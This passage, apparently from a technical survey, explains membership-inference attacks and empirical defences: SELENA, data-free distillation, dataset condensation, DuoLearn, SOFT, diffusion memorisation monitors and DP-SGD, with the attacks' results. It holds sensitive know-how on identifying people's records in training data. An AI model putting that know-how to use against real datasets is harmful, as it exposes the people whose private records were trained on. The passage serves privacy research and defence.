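The main drawback is the extra computation. Training the sub-models one after another on CIFAR-100 and then distilling them took 29.6 hours instead of 1.8. Training all 25 at the same time would cut this to about three hours but would need 25 processors.

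These results are good evidence that SELENA reduces average leakage. Tang and colleagues did not use LiRA or report TPR at low FPR, so the results provide little evidence about leakage for the most exposed records.

### How a near-duplicate carries the wrong label

In SELENA, a training record cannot influence its own label, but it can influence the labels of similar records. The theorem does not cover this influence because it concerns a single answer from the ensemble, while the released model is distilled from the ensemble's answers for every training record.

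Suppose A is a picture of a frog with the wrong label "truck", and C is a nearly identical picture with the correct label. In the example with five sub-models, 1 and 2 label C, and both trained on A. They will probably label C "truck", and the released model will learn that label. Without A in the training data, they would have labelled C "frog". An attacker who queries the released model with A can therefore detect A's membership through C, even though A's own label comes from sub-models that never trained on it.

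With the full 25 sub-models, ten would label C, and on average six of those ten would have trained on A. If those six gave "truck" a probability of 1 and the other four gave "frog" a probability of 1, C's label would give "truck" a probability of 0.6.

Tang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove privacy for datasets in which two almost identical records have different labels, but argued that such pairs are rare in practice. To check, they matched each CIFAR-100 training image with the most similar test image from another class, as measured by pixel distance. The training image's membership affected the ensemble's answer for its match only when the two were very close. Only 6 of the 50,000 training images had a match at the smallest distance they tested.

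If six patients in a hospital dataset were exposed, it would not help them that such cases are rare. Pixel distance can also miss pairs that a neural network treats as similar. Aerni and colleagues used another network's internal representation of each image to search CIFAR-10 for similar pairs with different labels. They found several, including a bird that closely resembles another bird labelled "airplane", and a hairless cat that resembles a small dog.

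### Testing SELENA with near-duplicate canaries

Aerni and colleagues designed canaries to imitate such pairs. They took 250 images, added a copy of each, and gave one image in every pair a random wrong label. Each of the 500 images then had an independent 50% chance of being in a model's training data. They ran LiRA without any special adaptation and counted only its success on the mislabelled images. They also tested ordinary images, mislabelled images without copies, and mislabelled images with a copy that was always in the training data:

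| Images attacked | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 6.8% |
| Mislabelled, no copy added | 13.8% |
| Mislabelled, correctly labelled copy present half the time | 52.7% |
| Mislabelled, copy with the same wrong label always present | 99.7% |

The design limits the third figure to about 50%, because the attack relies on the copy to carry the wrong label into the released model, and half of the mislabelled members have no copy. The extra 2.7 points could come from members that leak a little without a copy, as in the row above.

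The last row shows the result without this limit, but in a less realistic situation. Aerni and colleagues found no pair of near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 with both images mislabelled, and they compare the set-up to an attack that tampers with the training data. The copies in the third row are also more alike than natural pairs, so 52.7% may overstate the leakage from natural ones.

The 13.8% does not depend on artificial copies, because ordinary neighbours in the training set were enough to pass on some of the wrong labels. Aerni and colleagues showed this by attacking the Split-AI ensemble directly. They did no better than guessing when they queried it with a mislabelled image, as the theorem predicts, but when they used that image's nearest neighbour among the other training images, the attack worked about as well as it did on the released model.

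A developer could try to repair SELENA by holding out near-duplicates from the same sub-models, so that no sub-model trained on A in the example would label C. But similarity is a matter of degree, and the result for images without copies suggests that fairly loose resemblance can be enough. Grouping records more broadly would also leave less freedom to spread them across the sub-models.

### Distillation with public data

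SELENA's released model still trains on the sensitive records, though with new labels. Other designs never train the released model on those records. Tang and colleagues describe one such defence, proposed by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in which a model trained on private records labels public ones, and the released model trains only on the public records.

An older method, PATE, also relies on public data but has a formal guarantee. It divides the private records into separate groups, trains a model on each, and labels each public record by a vote among the models. Adding noise to the vote counts provides differential privacy. SELENA also trains many models, but without the noise, the separate groups or the public data.

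Tang and colleagues relabelled the training data instead of using public data mainly because suitable public data may not exist. A hospital, for example, may have no public records that resemble its patients' records closely enough. Labelling public data without PATE's noise could also still allow the kind of leakage found in SELENA. A model that had memorised the mislabelled frog could label a similar public picture "truck".

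### Data-free distillation

Data-free distillation replaces the public records with artificial ones. Aerni and colleagues tested a version that works as follows:

1. Train a first model, the teacher, on the private images.
2. Train a generator to produce images that suit the teacher. Many networks store the average and spread of their internal signals during training, and the generator adjusts its images until they produce similar values.
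3. Ask the teacher for its confidence vectors on the generated images, and train a second model, the student, to reproduce them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, adding new images each time.

The experiment ran for 240 rounds with 256 new images in each, or about 61,000 images in total. The student reached 92.4% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 without training on any real images, while an undefended model reached 94.5%.

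Some earlier work had treated synthetic data as private because the generated images look nothing like the originals, but standard LiRA identified 72.2% of mislabelled canaries at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Of the five defences that Aerni and colleagues studied, only RelaxLoss leaked more on these canaries. The same attack identified only 1.3% of ordinary members, the lowest figure of the five, which had seemed to support the earlier view.

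The student never received the canaries or their wrong labels, so it must have learned about them from the teacher's answers on generated images. Aerni and colleagues left the question of exactly how this happened to later work. Some generated images may share features with a memorised canary, leading the teacher to assign some probability to the canary's wrong label. This would resemble the leak in SELENA, with a synthetic image in place of the near-duplicate.

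Aerni and colleagues also tried to build a stronger attack against this defence, but failed. The 72.2% therefore comes from an attack that does not exploit how the student was trained.

### The dispute over dataset condensation

Dataset condensation shrinks a large training set to a small synthetic one, often about 1% of the size, that is still useful for training. Researchers developed it to save computation. *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) argued that it also protects privacy, and won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

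They concentrated on a method called distribution matching. It starts from a small set of images, which can be real training images or random noise, and adjusts them to minimise

E ‖ mean of ψ(x) over the real images − mean of ψ(s) over the synthetic images ‖²

Here ψ is a neural network with random weights that turns an image into a list of features, and E averages over many such networks. The method matches the averages separately for each class. When a class has thousands of real images, each image has only a small effect on the average.

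Dong and colleagues found that real images used as the starting point for condensation remained exposed. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could tell them from other training images with an advantage of 64%. When condensation started from random noise, the attacker's advantage over the whole dataset was 1.06%, with a standard deviation of 1.20, which is indistinguishable from guessing. For a baseline model trained on a random 1% of the real images, they reported an attack advantage of 92.8%.

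Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, replied that the comparison was wrong. The attacker had to distinguish the chosen 1% from an equal number of other images for the baseline, but had to recognise members from the full training set for condensation from noise. When they applied the second test to the baseline, the attacker's advantage was only 1.6%. It could not have exceeded 2%, because the model never trained on most of the members.

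Condensation's 1.06% was therefore not significantly better than the baseline. The baseline still badly exposes the people in the random 1%, so an average advantage close to zero is poor evidence that either method is safe.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr showed that condensation could expose an individual. They made two versions of CIFAR-10 that differed by a single image, with one class cut to one image in the first version and two in the second. They ran distribution matching from random noise on each version, trained models on the results, and could tell the versions apart every time. The second image had a large effect on the average because the class had so few images.

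They also objected to the claim that this privacy was free. The model trained on condensed CIFAR-10 images had a test accuracy of 59%, while the best ordinary models exceeded 96%. They used DP-SGD to train the same type of network to 61% accuracy with a formal privacy guarantee, and attacks worked about as poorly on it as on the model trained on condensed images.

### Problems with the condensation proof

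Dong and colleagues supported their experiments with a theoretical bound. If a training set of n images is turned into m synthetic ones, removing one real image changes the distribution of the trained model's weights by at most an amount of order m/n. The bound applies only to real images that were not used as starting points for the synthetic ones.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr identified two problems with it. The first is that the proof assumes the features are linear functions of the image. In that case, distribution matching just moves every starting image by the same amount, until their average equals the average of the real data:

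new image = starting image − average starting image + average real image

Suppose each image were a single number. If the starting images were 2, 4 and 9 and the real average was 6, the method would add 1 to each, giving 3, 5 and 10. Starting images of random noise would still be random noise, which is useless for training. Real starting images would hardly change, because a random sample already has nearly the right average. The theorem therefore covers a version of the method that doesn't learn anything useful. Dong and colleagues discuss an extension to non-linear features, but support it partly with experiments.

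The second problem is that the proof assumes training picks a set of weights with probability proportional to exp(−total loss), which real training does not do. Picking weights with this probability is the exponential mechanism, a standard way to achieve differential privacy, so the assumption already provides much of the privacy that the proof is meant to establish.

Dong and colleagues also reported an "empirical" ε of 2.30 for distribution matching on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. In differential privacy, e^ε is the factor that limits any one record's effect. They estimated ε from an attack as log(TPR/FPR), so 2.30 means the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) was ten times its false-positive rate (FPR). They then compared this figure with the proven ε of other methods.

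An attack can only give a lower bound on the leakage. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr also point out that an estimate of just 0.2 for the whole dataset could mean that one tenth of the records are fully exposed and the rest are perfectly protected.

Zheng and Li also call the claimed connection with differential privacy "unfortunately problematic". They propose two condensation algorithms that do satisfy differential privacy.

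### Condensation tested on canaries

In 2025, Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, tested newer condensation methods with 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 canaries. They trained 32 models for each defence and attacked only the final models:

| Condensation method | Starting images | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Private | 84.3% | 18.0% |
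| Distribution matching | Random noise | 72.5% | 0.24% |
| Distribution matching | Unrelated images | 75.0% | 0.18% |
| Gradient matching | Private | 84.4% | 17.7% |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | Private | 81.8% | 1.5% |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | Unrelated images | 80.4% | 0.18% |
| Trajectory matching (DATM) | Private | 84.5% | 1.3% |

(Gradient matching makes the synthetic images push a network's weights in the same direction as the real ones. Trajectory matching compares the path of the weights over many training steps.)

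These results are better than the 2022 dispute might suggest. Trajectory matching that started from unrelated images reached 80.4% accuracy, and the attack on the canaries was barely better than guessing. But an undefended model reached 94.8% accuracy, and distribution matching lost about ten points when it did not start from private images.

Mislabelled canaries may also be too easy a test for condensation, because a single frog image labelled as a truck has little effect on the average of several thousand truck images. The earlier experiment with only one or two images in a class suggests that records from very small classes, such as those of patients with a rare diagnosis, would make better canaries.

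The synthetic data can leak private information too, not just the final model. Zhao and Zhang found that some methods with low attack success produced synthetic images that looked almost identical to private ones. They do not count this as meaningful privacy. Anyone who obtained the synthetic images could recognise the originals without attacking the model.

Zhao and Zhang also tested coreset selection, which trains on a chosen subset of the real records. They kept 20,000 of the 50,000 images. Random selection kept about 40% of the mislabelled canaries, while a method that prefers images the model repeatedly learns and forgets kept 74%. The second method raised test accuracy from 90.6% to 92.6% but also leaked considerably more. Leaving images out protected the people in them, but some ordinary images that had been safe in the full dataset became much easier to identify in the smaller one.

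### When the synthetic data itself is public

Many organisations want to share synthetic data rather than a model trained on it, which gives an attacker more information. *Synthetic Data* (2020) found that an attacker with access to a synthetic dataset could confidently infer that outlier records were in the original data, unless the generator had explicit privacy protection. Differential privacy protected these records but made the data much less useful. Two popular implementations also failed to meet their formal guarantees because their developers made mistakes when implementing the algorithms.

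Later work still used visual appearance as evidence of privacy. *Real-Fake* (2023) adapted an image generator to private pictures from ten ImageNet classes and trained a classifier only on its output. LiRA was less successful against this classifier than against one trained on the real pictures. The paper also compares synthetic images with the most similar real ones and concludes that, at least visually, they should provide enough privacy. Neither result is sufficient evidence of privacy, because data-free distillation passed both kinds of test and still exposed most of its canaries.

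Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, examined how common this reasoning is by searching papers from three major conferences in 2024 and 2025 for synthetic data and privacy claims. At ICML 2025, only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data supported their privacy claims with a formal guarantee or an attack. Many companies that sell synthetic data check mainly for exact copies of real records, or cite security certificates that do not require testing for inference attacks.

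Zhao and colleagues collect recent evidence that such checks miss much of the leakage. Some image generators reconstruct their training images more accurately than other images, so attackers can recognise the training images even when the generator never outputs a copy. Synthetic tables can pass tests of their distance from real records and still reveal membership. The risk is again higher for people with unusual records, because a rare combination of features may come from only one person, while common patterns come from many.

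## Defences for fine-tuned language models and image generators

Most defences so far protect classifiers, which return one short list of probabilities for each record. A language model makes hundreds of predictions for a single document, and an image generator makes many for a single picture. Any of these predictions can reveal membership, so a defence has more to protect and an evaluator can more easily miss a leak.

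### Many small signals instead of one

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token. The simplest attack averages these losses over a document and classifies the document as a member if the average is low. Ordinary prose gets a low average even when the model did not train on it, so stronger attacks compare the average with the loss on the same document of a reference model that did not train on the private data.

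Leakage is easiest to show after fine-tuning, which continues the training of a general-purpose model on a smaller dataset. A model typically sees each text about once in pre-training, among a vast number of others, but may go through a few thousand private documents several times in fine-tuning. The original model is often public too, so an attacker can compare the fine-tuned model with it. *SOFT* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that most attacks on pre-trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, did little better than guessing. After three passes of fine-tuning, some attacks reached an AUC of 0.9, and even one pass leaked a good deal.

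Averaging the losses obscures much of the signal. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compared the losses of a Pythia model on 10 million tokens before and after fine-tuning on educational texts. The loss fell most on terms that occur throughout the dataset, and it fell about as much for non-members as for members. The differences that help identify members were smaller and scattered through the text.

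The WBC attack slides windows of 2 to 40 tokens along the document. Each window counts as one vote for membership if the fine-tuned model's loss in it is lower than the original model's. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss on every token of a ten-token member by 0.2. In a ten-token non-member, it lowers the loss on the fifth token, a technical term, by 5.0 and raises the loss on the other nine by 0.1. The average improvement is 0.20 for the member and 0.41 for the non-member, so an attack based on averages ranks the non-member as more likely to be a member. With windows of three tokens, the member gets eight votes out of eight and the non-member gets only three.

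Across eleven datasets, WBC identified 14.6% of members on average at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.2% for the strongest earlier attack. Larger models leaked more. WBC performed close to guessing on a model with 160 million parameters but identified 56.6% of members on GPT-J, which has six billion.

LiRA also needs changes to work well on text because, as Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) note in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, the losses on neighbouring tokens depend on one another. They replaced LiRA's two bell curves for the average loss with two multi-dimensional ones that describe the losses on all tokens and the correlations between them. With 128 tokens, there are thousands of correlations to estimate, so they used a statistical method that works with few shadow models. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the adapted attack uncovered up to 87.5 times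 more memorisation than LiRA on the average loss. A defence that passes a test with the average loss may therefore still leak a great deal.

### When a test detects the date instead of membership

Most evaluators cannot retrain a large language model, so they usually pick members and non-members after training. An old Wikipedia article was probably in the training data, and an article about an event after the model's release cannot have been. But the two groups differ in date as well as in membership. A model tends to have a higher loss on names and events that did not exist when it was trained, so a loss threshold can separate the groups even if the model has memorised nothing.

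This happened with WikiMIA, a widely used set of Wikipedia texts. Papers reported AUCs as high as 0.98 for attacks on pre-trained models. According to Zhang and colleagues, both Duan and colleagues and Maini and colleagues then traced the high figures to the difference in dates. In later tests, most of these attacks were largely ineffective on pre-training data. A difference in topic or source can mislead in the same way.

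A bag-of-words classifier is a simple check for this problem. It learns to separate members from non-members by the words they contain, without querying the model. Its AUC should be about 0.5, and a much higher value means that the two groups of texts differ. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it scored close to 0.5 on five datasets but 0.70 on code from GitHub. Most attacks on the pre-trained model scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on the same code, so those scores are not evidence that the attacks detected membership.

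Another problem is that a text outside the training data may share most of its content with one inside it, because programs reuse the same functions and news sites reprint the same reports. Some test sets leave out non-members that share too many long word sequences with the training data, but filtering only the non-members can itself make them differ from the members.

A sound test avoids these problems by choosing the members at random:

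1. Collect all the records from the same source and period, and remove near-duplicates.
2. Flip a coin for each record to decide whether it goes into the training data.
3. Fine-tune the model on the chosen records and attack both groups.
4. Run the bag-of-words classifier on the two groups, and run the same attack on the model as it was before fine-tuning. Both should do no better than guessing.

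Any remaining difference between the groups is then due to chance.

Random assignment is fairly easy for fine-tuning, but normally only the developer can do it for pre-training. Failed attacks on pre-trained models are weak evidence that those models are safe. Rossi and colleagues note that current attacks cannot reliably prove the presence or absence of memorisation in large language models.

### DuoLearn: learning some tokens and unlearning others

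Tran, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning*, introduced DuoLearn, which decides token by token what the model should learn. The developer first fine-tunes a reference model of the same design on a separate set of similar texts. During training, each token t then gets the score

s(t) = log P_ref(t) − log P(t)

where P_ref(t) and P(t) are the probabilities that the reference model and the model in training give to the token, given the text before it. The score equals the training model's loss minus the reference model's loss.

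Tran and colleagues call the tokens with the highest scores in a batch "hard". The model is worse at predicting them than the reference model, so it still has something to learn. They call the tokens with the lowest scores "memorised" if those scores are at or below a threshold τ. The model predicts these much better than a model that learned only from similar texts. For GPT-2, a small language model, they treated 60% of tokens as hard and up to 20% as memorised, with τ = 0, and ignored the rest.

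Suppose a batch consists of the five tokens in "The patient received warfarin daily":

| Token | Probability, model in training | Probability, reference model | Score | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | Learn |
| patient | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.29 | Learn |
| received | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.18 | Learn |
| warfarin | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 | Unlearn |
| daily | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.15 | Ignore |

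The training objective combines the two sets:

loss = average loss on hard tokens − α · average loss on memorised tokens

With α = 0.8, the value here is 1.40 − 0.8 × 0.51 = 0.99. A training step that reduces it makes the model better at predicting the first three tokens and worse at predicting "warfarin". RelaxLoss also uses gradient ascent, but on whole batches, whereas DuoLearn can raise the loss on one word and lower it on the next.

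The reference model has to be trained on text about the subject. When Tran and colleagues used the original pre-trained model instead, attacks still failed, but the fine-tuned model became clearly worse at predicting new text. The findings of Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a fine-tuned model improves most over a general-purpose model on the vocabulary of the field, so DuoLearn would unlearn the terms that fine-tuning is supposed to teach.

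### Attacks on DuoLearn

Tran and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 3,000 texts each from Wikipedia and from CC-News, a collection of news articles. They measured quality by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token on new text, so lower is better. These are the results for the strongest of their four standard attacks, which subtracts the loss of the attacker's own reference model:

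| Model and dataset | Perplexity: before fine-tuning, ordinary fine-tuning, DuoLearn | AUC: ordinary, DuoLearn | TPR at 1% FPR: ordinary, DuoLearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 34.4, 12.7, 13.6 | 0.967, 0.463 | 57.4%, 1.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B, Wikipedia | 10.3, 6.4, 6.6 | 0.985, 0.485 | 44.0%, 3.0% |
| Llama-2 7B, Wikipedia | 7.0, 3.8, 4.0 | 0.936, 0.440 | 17.0%, 0.2% |
| GPT-2, CC-News | 29.4, 21.9, 23.7 | 0.855, 0.495 | 2.6%, 2.2% |
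| Pythia 1.4B, CC-News | 14.0, 11.9, 12.7 | 0.857, 0.460 | 0.8%, 2.0% |
| Llama-2 7B, CC-News | 9.4, 6.3, 6.4 | 0.798, 0.482 | 1.8%, 2.0% |

DuoLearn raised perplexity by 2% to 9% and kept most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Its perplexity was lower than that of DP-SGD, which left GPT-2 at 18.5 on Wikipedia. One training pass on Pythia took about 36% longer than usual.

On Wikipedia, DuoLearn prevented nearly all the confident identifications. On CC-News, the attack identified few members at a 1% false-positive rate even without a defence, so those results provide little evidence about the most exposed texts. The AUC of 0.440 for Llama-2 may be a sign of overcorrection, since an attacker who reversed the scores would reach 0.560.

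Tran and colleagues also tested Goldfish, a simpler defence from 2024 that leaves a fixed selection of tokens out of the training loss. Goldfish was designed to stop models from reproducing training text word for word. With a quarter of the tokens left out, the attack on GPT-2 still had an AUC of 0.954 on Wikipedia. A model can learn an omitted token through its connections with the rest of the text, which is why DuoLearn actively unlearns tokens. Without the unlearning term, DuoLearn reduced the risk only slightly.

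None of these tests included an attacker who knew how DuoLearn works. The most demanding test used Precurious, an attack in which the attacker supplies a tampered model for the victim to fine-tune. DuoLearn reduced the attack's AUC from 0.911 to 0.499.

The choice of attacks favours the defence. Apart from the choice of reference model, DuoLearn's score is the same quantity that the strongest attack averages, so training against it will defeat an attack based on it. But an average close to zero can hide a pattern in which the loss is slightly low on most tokens and very high on a few. WBC's votes might still reveal this pattern, because they are insensitive to a few extreme tokens. An attacker could also train shadow models with DuoLearn and use the version of LiRA that takes every token into account.

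### SOFT: paraphrasing the easiest texts

SOFT, which Zhang and colleagues developed for fine-tuning, changes the training texts instead of the loss:

1. Train the model once on all the original texts.
2. Before each later pass, calculate the model's average loss on a separate validation set.
3. Replace every training text whose loss is below this average with a paraphrase. By default, the paraphrase keeps the first half of the text and rewrites the second half.
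4. Train on the mixture of paraphrased and original texts.

A model that learns the content from different wording should have less reason to favour the exact original. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B on 1,000 texts from each of six sources, including arXiv papers, PubMed and Wikipedia. The strongest attack on the undefended models was the ratio attack, which divides the target's loss by that of a reference model. These are its averages over the six sources:

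| Model | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.494 | 1.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.948 | 83.8% |
| SOFT | 0.546 | 4.7% |

On the arXiv papers, standard fine-tuning lowered perplexity from 12.26 to 9.78. SOFT lowered it to 10.49, about 71% of that improvement, and added about 16% to the computation. Fine-tuning with LoRA also reduced leakage, but less than SOFT did. The average AUC over all ten attacks was 0.641 with LoRA and 0.540 with SOFT.

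### Attackers who know about SOFT

Zhang and colleagues tested three adaptive attacks on the arXiv papers. One attacker paraphrased each candidate text several times with the same language model and combined the membership scores. Another knew all the paraphrasing settings and attacked the paraphrases directly. A third ignored paraphrases and attacked only original text that SOFT had left in place.

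| Defence and attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, ensemble attack | 0.807 | 25.8% |
| SOFT, ensemble attack | 0.568 | 3.3% |
| SOFT, several paraphrases of each text | 0.595 | 14.9% |
| SOFT, known paraphrasing settings | 0.575 | 13.6% |
| SOFT, original text only | 0.651 | 8.6% |

The ensemble attack combines several simpler ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SOFT's performance "remains unaffected". This is roughly true of the AUC for the two paraphrasing attacks, but the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate more than quadrupled, from 3.3% to as much as 14.9%. SOFT lost over half of its protection on this measure. The increase is large, but the exact figures are uncertain because the test had 1,000 non-members, so a 1% rate corresponds to ten false positives.

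The attack success rate before any defence also looks low in this comparison. On the undefended arXiv model, the ratio attack identified 89.2% of members, compared with 25.8% for the ensemble. Its reference model was OpenLLaMA-7B rather than the original Llama-3.2 model, although the attacker was assumed to have access to both versions of the target. Chen and colleagues found that WBC worked best with the original model as the reference.

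The way SOFT chooses which texts to reword could leave unusual ones exposed. Suppose the average validation loss is 2.3, and a strange document has a loss of 5.0 on models that did not train on it. Training might lower this to 3.0. SOFT would still count the document as safe, because 3.0 is above 2.3, and would keep training on the original wording. An attacker who compared the 3.0 with the 5.0 from other models would notice the drop. Zhang and colleagues did not test SOFT against LiRA or with canaries, the obvious ways to look for this kind of leakage.

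SOFT's protection also depends on the paraphraser. SOFT normally uses commercial models such as GPT-4 or Claude 3.5, so the developer may have to send the private texts to another company. Zhang and colleagues also tested BART, an open model that a developer can run privately. With BART, the simple loss attack on the arXiv papers identified 13.7% of members, about the same as the 13.1% without any defence. The ratio attack identified 14.5%, compared with 2.1% when SOFT used a commercial paraphraser. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless described BART's protection as comparable.

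### Newer attacks on fine-tuned models

SOFT withstood the WBC attack in a 2026 test by Chen and colleagues, reducing the attack's AUC from 0.837 to about 0.494. This is useful evidence because WBC is much stronger than the attacks in SOFT's original evaluation and uses local patterns that those attacks average away. However, six of the seven people who developed WBC had also worked on SOFT.

Tests of a single model can also underestimate the risk when an organisation trains several models on the same data. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the outputs of models that perform different tasks, such as estimating a person's age and recognising their face. If each model retains different information about a record, several weak signals can add up to a strong one. On a set of face images, the combined attack reached 86.9% accuracy and clearly beat the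 best attack on any single model. The tests also included Qwen3-1.7B, a language model. Differential privacy weakened the combined attack, with some drawbacks, but the attack still did better than attacks on one model. Another reason to test DuoLearn and SOFT this way is that each may leave different traces in models trained for different purposes.

### A monitor for memorisation in image generators

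Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn by removing noise from training pictures. At step t, the training procedure mixes a picture with random noise:

noisy picture = √a_t · picture + √(1 − a_t) · noise

The number a_t shrinks as t increases, so later steps contain less of the picture. The model learns to predict the noise, and its prediction error corresponds to the loss on each token in a language model. Attacks such as SecMI use these predictions at intermediate steps. These attacks require more access than most online services provide, because a customer normally receives only the finished picture.

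*Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, January 2026) presented an attack that needs only the finished picture, provided the attacker can choose the starting noise. It exploits a flaw in the usual training procedure. Even at Stable Diffusion's last noising step, √a_t is 0.068 instead of zero, so a faint trace of the training picture remains, and the fine-tuned model learns to connect this trace with the picture.

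The attacker runs the original public model's generation process backwards to turn the picture in question into noise that still carries some of its content. The attacker then gives this noise and the picture's caption to the fine-tuned model. If the result is close to the original picture, the attacker concludes that the picture was a member.

Lian and colleagues tried the attack against a defence from *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024). This defence monitors how strongly the caption influences the model's noise predictions, because an unusually strong influence is a sign of memorisation, and adjusts the training when it finds one. They also tested random cropping and flipping of the training pictures. The models were versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 2,500 photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned pictures:

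| Defence | SecMI, AUC | SecMI, TPR at 1% FPR | New attack, AUC | New attack, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.894 | 17.0% | 0.911 | 22.9% |
| Cropping and flipping | 0.894 | 16.8% | 0.905 | 21.8% |
| Memorisation monitor | 0.521 | 2.1% | 0.877 | 18.0% |
| Both | 0.512 | 1.9% | 0.867 | 17.9% |

With both measures in place, the new attack's AUC fell by 4.38 percentage points and its TPR by 5.00 (the paper writes both as percentages). The monitor alone accounts for most of the drop. An evaluator who had tried only SecMI would have concluded that almost no membership information leaked with the monitor in place.

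The new attack was not tailored to the monitor, so an attacker who knew about the monitor might do even better. The results probably differ because the monitor suppresses signs of memorisation in individual noise predictions, which SecMI measures, but does not stop the model from rebuilding a training image over the whole generation process.

A service could block the attack in this form by refusing starting noise from users. With random starting noise, the attack's AUC on the same photographs was only 0.622, and it identified 7.0% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The attack also became much weaker when another model wrote captions to replace the originals, with an AUC of 0.635. But refusing starting noise would not stop Feature-C, an older attack that trains shadow models and examines the pictures they generate. Feature-C identified 14.6% of members without a defence and 13.2% with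 both the monitor and the altered training pictures.

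## DP-SGD used as an empirical defence

Empirical defences exist because DP-SGD, the standard method of training with differential privacy, greatly reduces accuracy when its guarantee is strong. In 2024, Aerni and colleagues ran DP-SGD with so little noise that the guarantee was meaningless, and evaluated it only by how well it withstood attacks. On CIFAR-10, it protected the most exposed images much better than heuristic defences of similar accuracy.

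### How DP-SGD works

A gradient describes how the loss changes with each of the model's weights. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of records and moves the weights in the opposite direction. One unusual record can dominate that average. DP-SGD limits its influence in each training step:

1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each record.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by replacing g with g · min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length.
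4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the total. The number σ is called the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights with the result.

Suppose a model has two weights, the clipping threshold C is 1, and a batch contains two records with gradients (0.3, 0.4) and (6, 8). The first gradient has length 0.5, so it is unchanged. The second has length 10, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The total falls from (6.3, 8.4) to (0.9, 1.2), and the unusual second record now contributes twice as much as the first instead of twenty times as much. Adding noise of (0.1, −0.3) to the total and dividing by two gives a noisy average of (0.5, 0.45).

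*Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) explains why the clipping threshold C is hard to choose. The noise is proportional to C, so a large C means more noise, while a small C distorts the gradients and slows learning.

### The limit on any attack

Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

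P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Let D be the dataset with the record, and let S contain all the models for which an attacker would call the record a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

This holds for every attack and every record, however unusual. With δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε = 1 limits the TPR to about 0.27%, and ε = 4 limits it to 5.5%. At ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, which is no limit because the TPR can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the models for which the attacker says "non-member" gives a limit of 99.97%, which is still too weak to be useful in practice.

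Strong privacy guarantees reduce accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 summary of results on CIFAR-10, in which the best accuracy was 60% for ε of about 1, and exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8.

### Keeping the algorithm without the guarantee

Carlini and colleagues found in 2021 that much weaker DP-SGD settings still stopped their attack, LiRA. Clipping alone made it considerably less successful on CIFAR-10. With looser clipping and very little noise, it did no better than chance, although the proven ε was very large.

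Aerni and colleagues used this observation to set a standard for comparing DP-SGD with heuristic defences. They saw no reason to require a guarantee from DP-SGD when heuristic defences have none. Under their standard, the developer should instead choose the DP-SGD settings that give the best protection at the accuracy the application needs.

Earlier papers made DP-SGD look worse than it had to. Aerni and colleagues studied five defences, and none of the original evaluations of these defences included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most evaluations used the basic 2016 algorithm with a moderate guarantee, typically ε of 8 or less. They therefore compared accurate models that had no guarantee with an inaccurate DP-SGD model.

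Aerni and colleagues used several later improvements:

- **Several copies of each image.** They averaged the gradients of eight altered copies before clipping. This makes the gradient less erratic, and the image still counts as one record.
- **Group normalisation.** Many image networks rescale their internal signals using averages over the batch, which mixes the records together. Group normalisation uses only the record itself, so each record has its own gradient.
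- **Changes to the network.** They reversed the order of two operations in each layer and chose the starting weights differently.
- **Averaged weights.** They released a moving average of the weights from many training steps, which smooths out some of the noise.

They first tuned a version for the lowest ε that still allowed 88% accuracy. To reach 91%, they used published scaling rules to cut the batch size from 2,048 to 64 and the noise multiplier from 0.2 to 0.00625. Both fell by a factor of 32, so the noise in the averaged gradient stayed the same. But a single image could then make up 1/64 of the average instead of 1/2,048, so ε rose from about 3,600 to 180 million.

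### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Aerni and colleagues attacked the final DP-SGD models with LiRA. They tried three kinds of canaries (mislabelled images, images from another source and images of a single colour) and reported the highest leakage:

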